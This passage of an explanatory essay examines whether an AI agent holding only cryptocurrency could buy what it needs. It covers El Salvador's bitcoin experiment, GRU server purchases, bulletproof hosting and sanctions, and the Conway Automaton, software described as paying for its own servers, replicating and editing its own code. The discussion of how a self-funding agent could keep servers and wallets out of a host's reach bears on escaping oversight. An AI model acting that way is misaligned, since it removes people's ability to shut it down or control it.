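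Alvarez and colleagues think privacy explains part of the preference for cash, because cash is anonymous and Chivo required personal details. Another possible reason is that almost every business takes cash. More than half of the respondents paid for everything in cash.

These reasons matter less for an AI agent that holds only cryptocurrency, because it has no cash to fall back on. The agent depends on how many shops would accept cryptocurrency.

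### Shops that accepted bitcoin

Five months after the law took effect, slightly over 20 percent of businesses accepted bitcoin, at least nominally. That was almost as many as accepted cards such as Visa or Mastercard, at a little over 25 percent. This is the study's most encouraging figure for anyone who hopes to live on cryptocurrency.

This estimate may be too high. Alvarez and colleagues relied on business owners in the household survey, and on employees who knew which payments their employer took, instead of surveying a separate sample of businesses. A company with a thousand workers is much more likely to turn up in such a sample than a family shop, and most of the businesses that accepted bitcoin were large.

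Actual sales in bitcoin were less common.

| Survey | Date | Businesses with any bitcoin sales |
|---|---|---|
| FUSADES, a Salvadoran research foundation | Late 2021 | 10% |
| Alvarez and colleagues | February 2022 | 11.4% |
| El Salvador's Chamber of Commerce and Industry | February 2022 | 13.9% |
| FUSADES | October 2022 | 2.25% |

The last figure, which Kapsoli and Ponce report, is hard to compare with the others. The share of businesses that have ever made a bitcoin sale shouldn't fall by three quarters in a year, so FUSADES probably either asked about recent sales or surveyed a different mix of businesses. Even by the higher figures, many shops that accepted bitcoin had never been paid in it.

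Alvarez and colleagues also estimate that customers paid for 4.9 percent of all sales in bitcoin, which looks high compared with what households reported. Some of that spending probably came from the $30 bonus, which would have made the government the source of much of the demand. Of the businesses that accepted bitcoin, 81 percent saw no change in sales.

Few shops kept their bitcoin. Among businesses with bitcoin sales, 71 percent changed the money into dollars and withdrew it as cash, 17 percent changed it and left the dollars in Chivo, and 12 percent kept the bitcoin. If these answers are representative, only about 1.4 percent of all Salvadoran businesses received bitcoin and kept it. Blockchain records are consistent with these answers, as bitcoin entered Chivo in small, frequent amounts and left in large, occasional ones, with almost nothing building up.

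A shop can take bitcoin from anyone without another company's help if it keeps the coins, but if it wants dollars, someone has to convert them. In El Salvador, this conversion was free only because the state paid for it. Alvarez and colleagues asked Chivo wallet users what they would pay to change bitcoin into dollars, and the median answer was five cents. The researchers concluded that people wouldn't use the wallet without the subsidies.

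A dollar stablecoin might have done better than bitcoin in El Salvador, where prices are already in dollars. Chivo allows a rough comparison because its users could send dollars as easily as bitcoin. Active users sent about four times as many dollar payments as bitcoin payments on average, but a few heavy users made most of these. Removing the price risk seems to have helped without giving most people a reason to stop using cash.

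### The end of compulsory acceptance

In December 2024 El Salvador reached an agreement with the IMF on a $1.4 billion loan. The IMF had warned for years that bitcoin put the country's public finances at risk, and it made changes to the Bitcoin Law a condition of the loan. Congress, which Bukele's party controls, passed the changes on 29 January 2025, according to bne IntelliNews' *El Salvador's bitcoin dream falters despite lofty crypto hub ambitions* (2025). The IMF's board approved the loan four weeks later.

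Under the changes described in an IMF staff report (2025), private businesses can now choose whether to accept bitcoin. Nobody can pay taxes with it, and the state no longer has to provide a way to exchange it for dollars. Shops can't set their prices in bitcoin, though they can still convert a dollar price into bitcoin for a customer.

News reports disagree about whether bitcoin is still legal tender. bne IntelliNews says the law kept the term, while BBC News Mundo's *¿Qué pasó con el experimento de Bukele de convertir a El Salvador* (2026) says the dollar is again the only legal tender. According to the IMF, the law still uses the term but defines it as voluntary acceptance by the private sector. Customers can no longer insist on paying in bitcoin, so BBC News Mundo's account is closer to what happens in a shop.

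The government also promised to give up Chivo, originally by July 2025. In September 2026 it was handing control to a private operator, according to El Imparcial's *Bukele frena la compra de bitcoin con recursos públicos* (2026). The handover could affect shops more than the change in the law, because a private company has less reason to convert bitcoin for free.

Bitcoin payments were already rare before the law changed. In a survey by the polling institute Iudop, 91.8 percent of Salvadorans said they hadn't used bitcoin in 2024, the last full year in which acceptance was compulsory (El Pregonero, *El Salvador cumple 5 años de adopción del bitcóin*, 2026). Few remittances, the money that Salvadorans abroad send home, arrive in cryptocurrency either. In January 2026, cryptocurrency remittances came to about $5.5 million, which was 128 percent more than a year earlier but only 0.73 percent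 of the total (Estrategia & Negocios, *Envío de remesas en criptomonedas a El Salvador creció 128 % en enero*, 2026).

El Zonte, a village on the Pacific coast, was probably the place where bitcoin payments were most likely to last. A wealthy outsider had put money into getting people there to use bitcoin before the bitcoin law, according to Ayala (2026), in *Bitcóin en El Salvador*. When Ayala's news agency visited in September 2022, the owner of a small pizzeria was happy to take bitcoin. By 2026 most customers in the village were using cards or cash. Muth (2026), in *Bitcoin in El Salvador after 5 years*, repeats a story from the bitcoin developer Jon Atack. When he tried to pay with bitcoin at a restaurant there, an employee told him it was "this month's first Bitcoin payment".

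The story is second-hand and concerns one restaurant, but the same account says that some staff in El Zonte have forgotten how to use the payment apps. Even an agent that understands bitcoin could have trouble spending it there if too few other customers pay with it for staff to remember how to accept it.

### How much people spend elsewhere

Trillions of dollars move in stablecoins every year, but stablecoins account for only around 0.1 percent of cashless payments in the United States, according to Visa's *Stablecoins* (2026). Visa's count for 2025, which covers USDC, USDT and PayPal's PYUSD and excludes automated transfers by bots, explains most of the gap. Visa calls transfers below $250 "retail-sized".

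| Size of transfer in 2025 | Number | Total value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $250 | 1.3 billion | $69.8 billion | About $54 |
| $250 or more | 0.98 billion | About $11.6 trillion | About $12,000 |

The transfer counts and the $69.8 billion come from Visa, which puts that sum at about 0.6 percent of the total value. The other values in the table follow from those figures. More than half of the transfers are small enough to be shopping, but nearly all the money moves in large ones. Visa says people currently use stablecoins mainly for trading and, in emerging markets, for access to dollars.

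Even the $69.8 billion counts transfers, not just purchases. A $50 transfer could be a payment to a shop, a gift to a cousin, a deposit at an exchange, or a move between two wallets with the same owner. One purchase can also produce several transfers if a processor passes the coins on to another company. The figure leaves out purchases above $250, and it covers the whole world, whereas the 0.1 percent covers only the United States. The two numbers therefore can't be converted into each other, but neither is evidence that many people buy groceries with stablecoins.

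PYUSD is a useful check because PayPal built it for everyday payments. Its retail-sized transfers came to $3.8 million in 2025, according to Visa, while the supply grew to more than $3 billion. That is a little over $1 in small transfers for every $1,000 of PYUSD. Visa also reports that purchases of stablecoins with its cards rose about sixfold between June and December 2025, but these purchases are the reverse of spending stablecoins.

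Counts of shops that accept cryptocurrency need similar care. In El Salvador, about half of the businesses that accepted bitcoin had never received any. A payment processor can widen this gap between acceptance and use by adding a cryptocurrency button to many online checkouts without the sellers learning how it works. Most of those sellers, like those who use Stripe, never hold the cryptocurrency themselves.

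For an agent, this kind of acceptance is probably more dependable than a shop's sign saying it takes bitcoin. The restaurant in El Zonte needed staff who knew how to take bitcoin, but an online checkout works the same way however often people pay with stablecoins. However, the buyer has to use a coin the processor supports, and if the processor withdraws the option, every shop loses it at once.

### Delivery, age checks and contracts

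At a shop that takes cryptocurrency, a customer can buy a meal, groceries or fuel without giving a name. An AI agent would need a human helper or a robot to collect the goods. A human helper doesn't need a bank account or an identity document, but shop cameras may record the helper.

Ordering goods online requires a delivery address instead of a person at the counter. Lichtenstein had to give one for his gold, as did the researchers who bought coffee with bitcoin. Even a seller that doesn't care who the buyer is needs an address, and the courier then has a record of where the parcel went. An agent has no home, so it would have to use the address of a person or a business. For parcels from abroad, customs officials may also need a named recipient to declare the goods and pay any duty.

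Paying in cryptocurrency doesn't remove age limits either. A seller of alcohol or tobacco has to check that the customer is old enough, just as with a cash buyer, and a courier may ask for identification at the door. An agent could pay for a bottle of wine, but an adult would have to receive it, and the seller might want to know that adult's age before shipping.

Contracts are harder because the seller relies on future payments. A landlord who accepts bitcoin for the first month's rent still wants to know who will owe the rest and who is liable for damage. Phone companies, lenders and car rental companies also want to know who is responsible. Paying in full in advance can reduce the risk of nonpayment, but a car rental company still needs to know who will be driving. An AI agent can't sign such a contract in its own right, so someone else would have to sign and take on the debt.

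Buyers may also have to identify themselves to get a refund. If a $300 phone arrives broken, the buyer may need to prove that they ordered it, arrange its return and wait for the seller to send back the coins. No bank can reverse the payment, so the safest purchases are cheap goods that work immediately. Digital goods such as gift card codes are the best choice because they need no delivery address and the buyer can often check within seconds whether they work.

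## Russian military intelligence buys servers and domains

Server space and domain names are digital goods too, so a buyer needs no delivery address. In July 2018 US prosecutors charged twelve officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, with hacking the Democratic Party and Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign in 2016 and publishing what they stole. The officers, who have not been tried, allegedly laundered more than $95,000 through cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin to pay for servers and other expenses, according to the US Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts 12 Russian Intelligence Officers for Hacking Offenses*.

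The sum is small for an operation of this size. The Bitfinex couple cashed out about as much at one exchange every two months.

### What the bitcoin bought

A server is a computer in a data center that a customer can rent and control over the internet. The officers allegedly used bitcoin to lease one in Malaysia, which hosted dcleaks.com, the website where they published stolen emails. They also used bitcoin to register the site's domain name, the address people type to reach it. They leased another server from a US company to control malware inside the party's networks, and two more to break into its cloud systems. They also bought look-alike domains such as account-gooogle.com to trick campaign staff into giving up passwords.

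The officers hid their identities from the sellers. They registered dcleaks.com as "Carrie Feehan" of New York, gave some sellers nonsensical addresses such as "usa Denver AZ", and spread their purchases over hundreds of email accounts. Many of the payments went through US companies that process payments for hosts and registrars, so sellers could accept bitcoin without handling it themselves. Prosecutors said paying in bitcoin let the officers avoid dealing directly with banks, which would have checked their identities more closely.

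It also helped that each purchase was cheap and paid for in advance. Unlike a landlord, a hosting company can simply switch off the server when the prepaid month ends. Nobody had reported the coins stolen, either. The officers had mined some of them, using their computers to help maintain the blockchain and earning new bitcoin as a reward. They got others from peer-to-peer markets and private exchangers. The operation as a whole was less independent of banks than its purchases were, because a government can pay for mining machines and electricity with ordinary money.

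That October, prosecutors charged seven GRU officers, including three from the first case, with hacking anti-doping officials and other targets. Prosecutors again described bitcoin as the main way the officers paid for servers and domains, according to CoinDesk's *Another US Indictment Links Bitcoin to Covert Russian Intelligence Activity* (2018).

### How reused coins connected the purchases

The officers collected payment requests in a few dedicated mailboxes, one of which received hundreds of requests from about 100 other email accounts. On 1 February 2016, that mailbox received an instruction to send 0.026043 bitcoin, then worth about $10, to a particular address. A payment of exactly that amount soon appeared on the blockchain. Anyone who could read the mailbox could match requests to public payments and link purchases requested from separate email accounts.

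Bitcoin payments also linked DCLeaks, which claimed to be the work of American activists, to "Guccifer 2.0", who claimed to be a lone Romanian hacker. On 14 March 2016 the officers used money from one bitcoin address to pay for an account with a VPN, a service that hides where a user is connecting from. On 28 April they spent the rest of the money at that address on the Malaysian server for dcleaks.com. They later used the VPN to log in to Guccifer 2.0's Twitter account.

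The mining operation linked the publishing to the hacking as well, since it funded both dcleaks.com and the look-alike domains.

To make such a link, investigators need blockchain data showing that two payments came from the same coins, and a seller's or processor's records showing what each payment bought. Even then, they know only that one unknown buyer made the purchases. The indictment also lists phrases that the officers searched for on a Moscow server during a 37-minute period, so investigators clearly had sources other than payments. They haven't disclosed how much the bitcoin trail helped them name anyone.

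### What a host and a registrar control

*Behind the Curtain* (2025), a study based on interviews at 24 hosting companies and web agencies in eleven countries, distinguishes managed hosting, where the company helps with setup and maintenance, from unmanaged hosting, where the customer does this work. An AI agent could manage an unmanaged server by itself, since the work consists of typing commands. But the hosting company still controls the machine. It can switch the server off, erase the disk or give police a copy, and it can see which internet addresses the customer connects from.

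A registrar sells the use of a domain name, usually by the year, and records where the name should lead. A registry keeps the master list of names with a particular ending, as Verisign does for .com. Either can disable a name. Verisign revoked the domain of a fraudulent trading site after a court order, according to American Banker's *Feds seize website used in massive crypto scheme*.

A server that loses its domain keeps running, but visitors can't find it by name. If the server itself is lost, the owner can point the domain at a new one, provided they kept a copy of the data. The host matters more to an agent, which may not need a domain at all, because a server also has a numerical address and can call other services without a name. The agent would need a domain to run a website for people or to send email they would trust.

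### Who has to give a name

ICANN, the nonprofit that accredits registrars for .com and other generic endings, requires them to collect the domain holder's name, postal address, phone number and email address. Its current Registration Data Policy took effect in August 2025. Its contract also requires registrars to check the format of these details and get a reply from the holder by email or phone within 15 days. If nobody replies, the registrar has to suspend the domain or check the details by hand. It can cancel the domain if the holder deliberately gave false details. Since April 2024, registrars have also had to act when they have good evidence that someone is using a domain for phishing or malware.

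None of this requires an identity document. A reply proves only that somebody reads the mailbox. A similar rule already applied when "Carrie Feehan" registered her domain.

Article 28 of NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive from 2022, goes a little further. Registries and registrars must keep accurate records of each domain holder's name, email address and phone number, and publish how they verify these details. They must answer justified requests for the data within 72 hours. The directive doesn't prescribe a method of verification, though its preamble suggests checking at least one means of contact, so countries and registries can choose whether to demand identity papers. Member states had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, but in May 2025 the European Commission was still pressing 19 of the 27 to finish.

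Investigators often begin with domain registration records. The US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2026) shows that an FBI agent who wanted to seize a website first looked up its public registration entry.

An agent would have trouble filling in the registration form honestly, since the domain holder has to be a person or an organization. It could name its owner, who would then be responsible for the domain, but if it makes up a name, the registrar can cancel the domain as soon as anyone complains.

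Neither set of rules makes a host identify the people who rent its servers. The US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, but hosts have mostly decided for themselves what information to ask for. Many ask for a card and a billing address because they worry about fraud and unpaid bills.

### MaxiDed's records

"Bulletproof" hosts promise to keep serving customers whom ordinary hosts would cut off for using their servers for attacks or fraud. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) uses the records of one such business, MaxiDed, which Dutch and Thai police closed in May 2018. The records cover more than seven years of orders, payments and complaints.

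The records look reliable. They agreed with a police wiretap that ran for over two years on one of MaxiDed's servers. In a ten-day sample of WebMoney payments, only 17 of 31 matched WebMoney's own data, but that data covered a single wallet and MaxiDed may have used others.

MaxiDed ran a marketplace where 14 outside merchants offered servers that they rented from 394 ordinary hosts. It had no network of its own and kept 20 percent of each sale. Most of the hosts probably did not know who was using their machines. Buyers paid in advance and got no refund if the host found out.

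Customers paid MaxiDed $3.4 million, 44 percent of it through WebMoney, an electronic payment service popular in Russia, and 39 percent in bitcoin. PayPal became hard to use in 2015, and MaxiDed stopped accepting it in early 2018 while adding eight more cryptocurrencies. Bitcoin was about to overtake WebMoney when the police arrived.

Although MaxiDed hosted criminals, its suppliers wanted to be paid in something other than bitcoin. It paid about $3.1 million to its merchants and the hosts it rented from directly, all through WebMoney, PayPal and a similar service. It had received at most $2.1 million in anything other than bitcoin, so the rest presumably came from converting bitcoin or from the owners' much more profitable file-sharing business.

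The records also show how long a rented server lasted.

| Riskiest use the seller allowed | Median monthly price | Median rental | Cut off early | Median days lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | 91 days | 16% | 10 |
| File sharing, streaming, adult content | $67 | 92 days | 18% | 23 |
| VPNs and download servers | $55 | 90 days | 23% | 28 |
| Spam tools, gambling, unlicensed drugs | $108 | 61 days | 20% | 13 |
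| Scanning other computers | $164 | 46 days | 15% | 3 |
| Faking the source of traffic | $174 | 31 days | 19% | 6 |

The customers at the bottom of the table paid three and a half times as much as those at the top and lost their servers slightly more often. The extra money bought permission to abuse the servers. The hosting was "bulletproof" mostly because customers rented for a month at a time and moved on. If each monthly rental has a 19 percent chance of ending early, and the risks are independent, the chance of completing twelve in a row is about 8 percent. An honest customer should do far better, since even the 16 percent in the first row comes largely from people who abused the cheaper servers anyway.

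Noroozian and colleagues looked for weak points in the business and found few. Fifteen ordinary hosts supplied half of the bulletproof servers sold, but the merchants could have used hundreds of others. Two merchants made 70 percent of the sales, though outsiders couldn't have known who they were. WebMoney could probably have crippled MaxiDed in its early years by refusing to process its payments. The move to bitcoin made this much harder, though exactly how much is uncertain because the researchers didn't study how MaxiDed's bitcoin reached an exchange.

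The best way to stop MaxiDed may have been to raise its costs. It made a profit of only about $280,000 in seven years, before wages and rent, so a modest increase could have put it out of business.

### Sanctions on hosts in 2025 and 2026

Governments have since tried to raise those costs with sanctions. In 2025 the United States sanctioned ZServers in February and Aeza Group, a host in St. Petersburg, in July. Americans may not do business with a sanctioned company, and the US Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft* warns that the department can impose civil penalties under strict liability, meaning even on people who didn't know they were breaking the rules. An American could be fined if their agent rented a server from Aeza without asking them.

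There is better evidence on the effect of the EU's sanctions against Stark Industries, a host that Russian hackers used heavily. The EU listed Stark, its chief executive and its owner on 20 May 2025, twelve days after the plan leaked to the press. In *One Step Ahead*, Recorded Future, a company that tracks cyber threats, used public network records to follow what happened and judged the sanctions largely ineffective. Stark had already begun moving its Russian equipment to another company in April. Nine days after the listing, its parent announced that everything now belonged to a new brand, run by WorkTitans, a Dutch company that presented itself as a recruitment agency.

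One reason may be that the EU had not sanctioned the parent company, PQ.Hosting. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site, writes that it had, but the listing details reproduced by Recorded Future name only Stark, its chief executive and its owner.

A year after the sanctions, on 18 May 2026, Dutch investigators arrested two men on suspicion of supplying resources to sanctioned parties and seized more than 800 servers. Customers received a message that their data was permanently lost. WorkTitans had rented server space and resold it, which hid the real users, according to SecurityWeek (2026). One of the suspects, Andrey Nesterenko, told KrebsOnSecurity that the equipment and customers had moved before the sanctions and that the move wasn't meant to evade them.

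The listing made the business illegal in the country where the servers stood, but they stayed in use until police seized them. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant found that the two men's networks were the ones most used in pro-Russian attacks on Danish government bodies in November 2025. Nesterenko's company disputes this finding.

European police can't raid a data center in St. Petersburg. The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Media Land, a hosting company there, in November 2025 (Willkie's *United States joins Australia and the United Kingdom to sanction Media Land*, 2025). The EU added it in July 2026, in its first cyber sanctions coordinated with Britain (InternetUA's *ЄС запровадив санкції проти низки росіян і компаній за кібератаки*, 2026). The EU's decision to list it eight months later is weak evidence that the first sanctions hadn't closed it. Police dismantled First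 VPN, a service that ransomware groups used, in May 2026, before the United States imposed sanctions in July (The Hacker News, 2026).

The EU may also get more direct tools, since one of its sanctions regimes allows it to ban transactions involving servers and network equipment (Martin, 2026, *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor*).

Seizing a host's domain disrupts it less than seizing its servers does. In October 2026 US authorities took the main domain of Virtualine, a Russian-speaking host. Kapko (2026) reports in *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* that its customers included ransomware groups and that it had received more criminal money that year than any other bulletproof host TRM Labs follows. TRM cautioned that the seizure didn't show that the operator had stopped working or that customers had lost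 their servers. Virtualine had advertised a plan to respond to official requests by moving the customer to another shell company and restarting the server, according to the US Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026).

Some criminals rent infrastructure from companies that must comply with court orders. Subsidiaries of Huione Group, the Cambodian owner of the brokers' marketplace, ran their internal systems on a cloud account until American authorities seized it, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Seizes Backend Infrastructure Used by the Huione Group*.

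### Keeping a server

The GRU could tolerate losing a server because its staff could rent another from a different host under a new false name, probably for a few hundred dollars. The malware, the stolen emails and the bitcoin keys could all be kept elsewhere.

An agent that runs on the server it rents is in a worse position, because the host can stop the agent itself. If the only copy of its wallet key is on that server's disk, the agent also loses its money. Owners can no longer access any wallet that existed only on one of the 800 servers in the Netherlands. A second copy at another host would reduce this risk, but it would add a second bill and require another company to keep accepting cryptocurrency. Even MaxiDed, which was eager for its customers' money, dropped eight of its 23 payment methods over time.

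This gives an agent doing lawful work a strong reason to choose an ordinary host, even one that asks more questions. It would pay less, and police would be much less likely to take every machine in the building. Seizures can still happen, as when Dutch police took a server from the Italian provider Autistici/Inventati at the request of US authorities, in a disputed case described in CircleID's *Dutch Police Seize Italian Internet Provider’s Server at US Request*. But ordinary hosts usually end contracts over abuse complaints or unpaid bills, and the agent could avoid both for as long as it earned enough to pay for its server. It couldn't easily argue its case if the host suspended it by mistake and asked to speak to the account holder.

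## The Conway Automaton: software that pays for its own server

The GRU had staff to choose a host, fill in its forms and find another if the first refused them. On 17 February 2026 a developer, Sigil Wen, announced the Automaton, software that he said could do this work itself. He wrote on X that he had built an AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human", according to CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI*. The Automaton uses USDC to buy servers, AI models and domain names from Wen's own service, Conway.

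Conway doesn't ask customers for a card, a bank account or identity papers, so an agent with only USDC could buy most of what it needs to keep running. But Wen had to get the machines and models from companies that wanted ordinary money.

### How the Automaton works

A person starts each automaton by running a setup program. According to *Automaton*, Conway Research's description of its own project, the creator enters a name, their wallet address and a "genesis prompt", the automaton's first instruction. The software then creates a wallet and signs in to Conway with the wallet's secret key instead of a username and password. The creator can add money with a one-line command.

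After that, the automaton runs in a loop. Each turn, an AI model receives the automaton's balance and a history of its actions, chooses the next step, uses a tool and reads the result. The tools include a Linux computer, domain registration and payments. Between turns, a timer program that Wen calls the heartbeat checks the balance.

The automaton uses one of the best models while it has plenty of money. When its balance gets low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops less urgent tasks. Near zero, it does as little as possible except look for income, and at zero it stops. *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026) points out that wallets for agents, x402 and timer loops already existed. Wen's addition was to combine them under the rule that the agent must earn enough to keep running.

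An automaton with money to spare can rent another machine, fund a new wallet and start a copy of itself. According to Cookie's *Web 4.0, perhaps the narrative most needed by cryptocurrency* (2026), the copy sends part of its income to its parent. Automatons can also edit their own code. Cookie reports that some critics called this "autonomous evolution" a scam, because the software only updated its packages and switched to newer models.

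### Who pays Conway's bills

The models included Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic, GPT-5.2 from OpenAI and Gemini 3 from Google. Nobody can download these and run them independently, so Conway needed an account with their developers or with a company that resells access, as well as servers. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview Wen gave two days after the announcement, reports that he was loading server credits $1,000 at a time, that agents used them up within minutes, and that he had maxed out his personal credit cards trying to keep up. He also wrote on the project's page that he had bought more physical servers.

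The automatons paid Wen in USDC and he paid his suppliers by card, so they could rely on his bank account instead of having their own. It isn't clear whether their payments covered his costs. A business whose customers pay in advance shouldn't need to max out its owner's cards within days, so Wen was probably either giving some capacity away or buying it ahead of demand.

Each automaton also depended on one supplier, Conway, for nearly everything. If Wen's card company had cut him off, the automatons could have lost both their servers and their models. Conway had no announced funding or company behind it in February, and Christopher wrote that its ability to deliver at any real scale was "yet to be verified".

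Conway Research also advertises domain names without any human account, but doesn't explain whose name the registrar records as the holder.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) names two services besides Conway that accept cryptocurrency for model access, OpenRouter and AI/ML API. These services also have to pay for the models they resell.

### One x402 payment, step by step

When a web server can't find a page, it returns the code 404. In 1997 the engineers who wrote the web's rules reserved another code, 402, for "Payment Required". It went almost unused for decades because card fees would have cost more than the small payments they had in mind. The exchange Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare developed the payment standard x402 around this code and launched it in May 2025. According to Visa, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit, now looks after the standard.

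Suppose an automaton wants to buy an answer from an AI model for two cents.

1. **Request.** The automaton asks the seller's server for the answer.
2. **Price.** The server returns code 402 with the price, the address to pay and the coins it accepts.
3. **Signed authorization.** The automaton's wallet signs a message that allows a transfer of exactly two cents in USDC to that address. Signing is free and doesn't move any money. The automaton repeats its request with the message attached.
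4. **Settlement.** A facilitator checks the message and submits it to the blockchain, where the USDC program moves the coins. The facilitator pays the network fee.
5. **Delivery.** The server sends the answer.

Because of the fourth step, the automaton doesn't need any ether to pay network fees. The typical payment on Base, the blockchain that Coinbase runs, is about 0.6 cents, and the network fee to deliver it is roughly a fifth of that, according to Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026).

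Software errors can cause a mismatch between payment and delivery. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found nine reports of payment failures among the problems developers had posted about 75 software projects. In some cases a server delivered work even though the payment had failed, and in another it rejected a payment that the buyer had authorized.

The seller and the facilitator also learn more than the blockchain shows. *Hardening x402* (2026) reports that each payment includes the web address of the purchase, a description and a reason for buying, all in plain text. A facilitator that works for many sellers could therefore compile a detailed record of what one agent buys, even if it never learns who owns the agent.

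Buying a two-cent answer through Conway depends on at least five businesses. Circle issues the USDC and can freeze it, Coinbase runs Base, a facilitator submits the payment, Conway sells the answer, and a company such as Anthropic runs the model. An automaton that can't pay through one facilitator could look for a seller that uses another, but it may have few alternatives. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that one facilitator handled 64 percent of x402 payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026. Bitquery later traced nine out of ten Base payments to 20 wallets funded by the same source, but couldn't identify who controlled them.

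### How much of the money comes from agents

An x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain whether an AI agent, a simple script or a person testing a website made it. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) tried to tell these payers apart for TRM Labs. He started with 198.9 million payments, worth about $52.7 million, made on three blockchains since May 2025. He removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk payments from only one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers. That left $25.62 million, about half of the money.

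Hodge applied two tests to this remainder. The permissive test counts a payer as a possible agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. The strict test also requires that the payer kept this up for months and either appears in a public registry of AI agents or paid more than one seller. The permissive test attributes about $1.9 million of the $25.62 million (7.5 percent) to agents, and the strict test about $154,000 (0.6 percent).

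Hodge puts agents' spending in 2026 at only $5,000 to $11,000 a month. That fits the strict test, since $154,000 over about 16 months averages a little under $10,000 a month. The permissive test would give around $120,000 a month, so Hodge's figure is best read as a low estimate.

The tests assume that an agent tries different services at different prices. Hodge concedes that this may leave out many agents, because an agent that does one job could pay the same seller the same amount every time. An automaton might also fail the tests. It joins the public registry when it starts, which helps with the strict test, but if it topped up its Conway balance $5 at a time, its average payment would be too large for either test. If it ran out of money after two weeks, it also couldn't show months of activity.

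The tests can also overcount, since a script that buys data at changing prices would pass the permissive test without any AI. Even the registry is weak evidence, because joining is voluntary and nobody verifies who owns an address. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 registered identities in August 2026, but 62 percent were on a blockchain where the registry's feedback system had only one entry for every 20 identities.

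Ling and colleagues looked at what time of day payments were made. A program that runs by itself can make payments at any hour, and the wallets that one operator used to pay itself were active at an almost constant rate. But wallets that paid independent, publicly advertised services had a strong daily rhythm, which suggests that many of the most believable customers were people using software during their day, or agents working for them, rather than automatons running alone.

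### Why the totals differ so much

Visa and Artemis counted $15.0 million in x402 payments up to 21 April 2026. Keyrock counted more than $73 million over nearly the same period, according to OpenZeppelin (2026). Visa's figure excludes payments that Artemis identified as tests or "wash" activity, in which someone pays themselves to make a service look busy. This probably explains much of the gap. Chainalysis found more than $50 million by September, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026).

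| Count | Period and blockchains | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa and Artemis | May 2025 to April 2026, several | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| Keyrock, in OpenZeppelin | May 2025 to April 2026 | 176 million | Over $73 million |
| Ling and colleagues | September 2025 to June 2026, Base | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Hodge, before screening | Since May 2025, three | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
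| Chainalysis, in FintecDaily | Up to September 2026, several | Over 165 million | Over $50 million |
| Jin and colleagues | 30 days to early August 2026, Base | 11.6 million | $639,049 |
| Bitquery | August 2026, five | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion |

Bitquery's total for one month is nearly 50 times what Hodge found in well over a year. Bitquery counted every USDC payment made with a signed authorization, the method that x402 uses, but other businesses use it too. A single service for moving USDC between blockchains accounted for 88 percent of the money. Without that service, the total for August was $317 million.

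The effect is easiest to see on Base, where Bitquery found 9.7 million payments in August and Jin and colleagues found 11.6 million in the 30 days before. The counts are similar, but Bitquery's payments were worth $35.9 million, 56 times the total found by Jin and colleagues. They included only payments through known x402 facilitators, which leaves out a small number of large transfers.

Bitquery separated agents from people mainly by price, attributing payments of about a cent or less to agents. Two repeating patterns made up 83 percent of those payments. One wallet on Base paid the same address about three times a second for 52 days. On Polygon, a few hundred addresses made 5.7 million one-cent payments, worth $57,115 in all, to a few dozen others. Bitquery attributes both patterns to agents, but Hodge's screens would remove at least the first because it has only one payer. The price limit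 also excludes most of the money. Chainalysis found that payments above $1 made up 95 percent of the value on Base, according to TFTC's *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows* (2026).

Ling and colleagues applied several counting rules to the same blockchain over the same 280 days and got very different totals. Counting every USDC transfer sent by an address that had ever submitted this type of payment gives $42.3 billion. Counting all payments with a signed authorization gives $772 million, and counting only those submitted by listed x402 facilitators gives $44.1 million.

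Ling and colleagues then checked whether the money reached anyone new. They grouped wallets that had the same source of funds and followed the coins to see whether they came back. In 21 percent of payments, the money provably ended up where it started, for example because a wallet had paid itself. Another 64 percent stayed within a group of linked wallets. Some of those payments could be a company's real business, recorded as transfers between its own accounts, so the researchers don't call them fake. At most $20.3 million might be genuine, and only $187,861 demonstrably went from an apparently unconnected payer to a service they could name.

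Websites rank x402 services by number of payments, and a service can inflate its count very cheaply because facilitators usually cover the network fees. In November 2025, three wallets made 27 million payments to themselves in about two weeks. Ling and colleagues estimate that facilitators paid about $356,000 in fees for all 136.7 million payments in their study. When the largest facilitator started charging for each payment on 1 January 2026, the number of daily payments fell by about 684,000, although some heavy users were also shutting down around then.

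Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* that users are refilling their wallets and spending faster, which suggests that developers are making these payments part of everyday work.

### What the money bought

Inference, the use of a trained AI model to produce output, was the largest category in Chainalysis's study, followed by data and search services. An automaton would buy much the same services, plus a server. Wallets in the United States made 88.1 percent of the inference payments. FintecDaily gives typical prices of two cents for a question and eight cents for a piece of code.

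Hodge's monthly figures are less steady. In late 2025, much of the money went to speculation on new tokens and a burst of payments to a single AI analysis service. Ling and colleagues found that the number of payments jumped in October with the launch of PING, a token that people could create by paying through x402. A single payment contract received most of the money in the first half of 2026, and spending on AI services rose again in the middle of the year.

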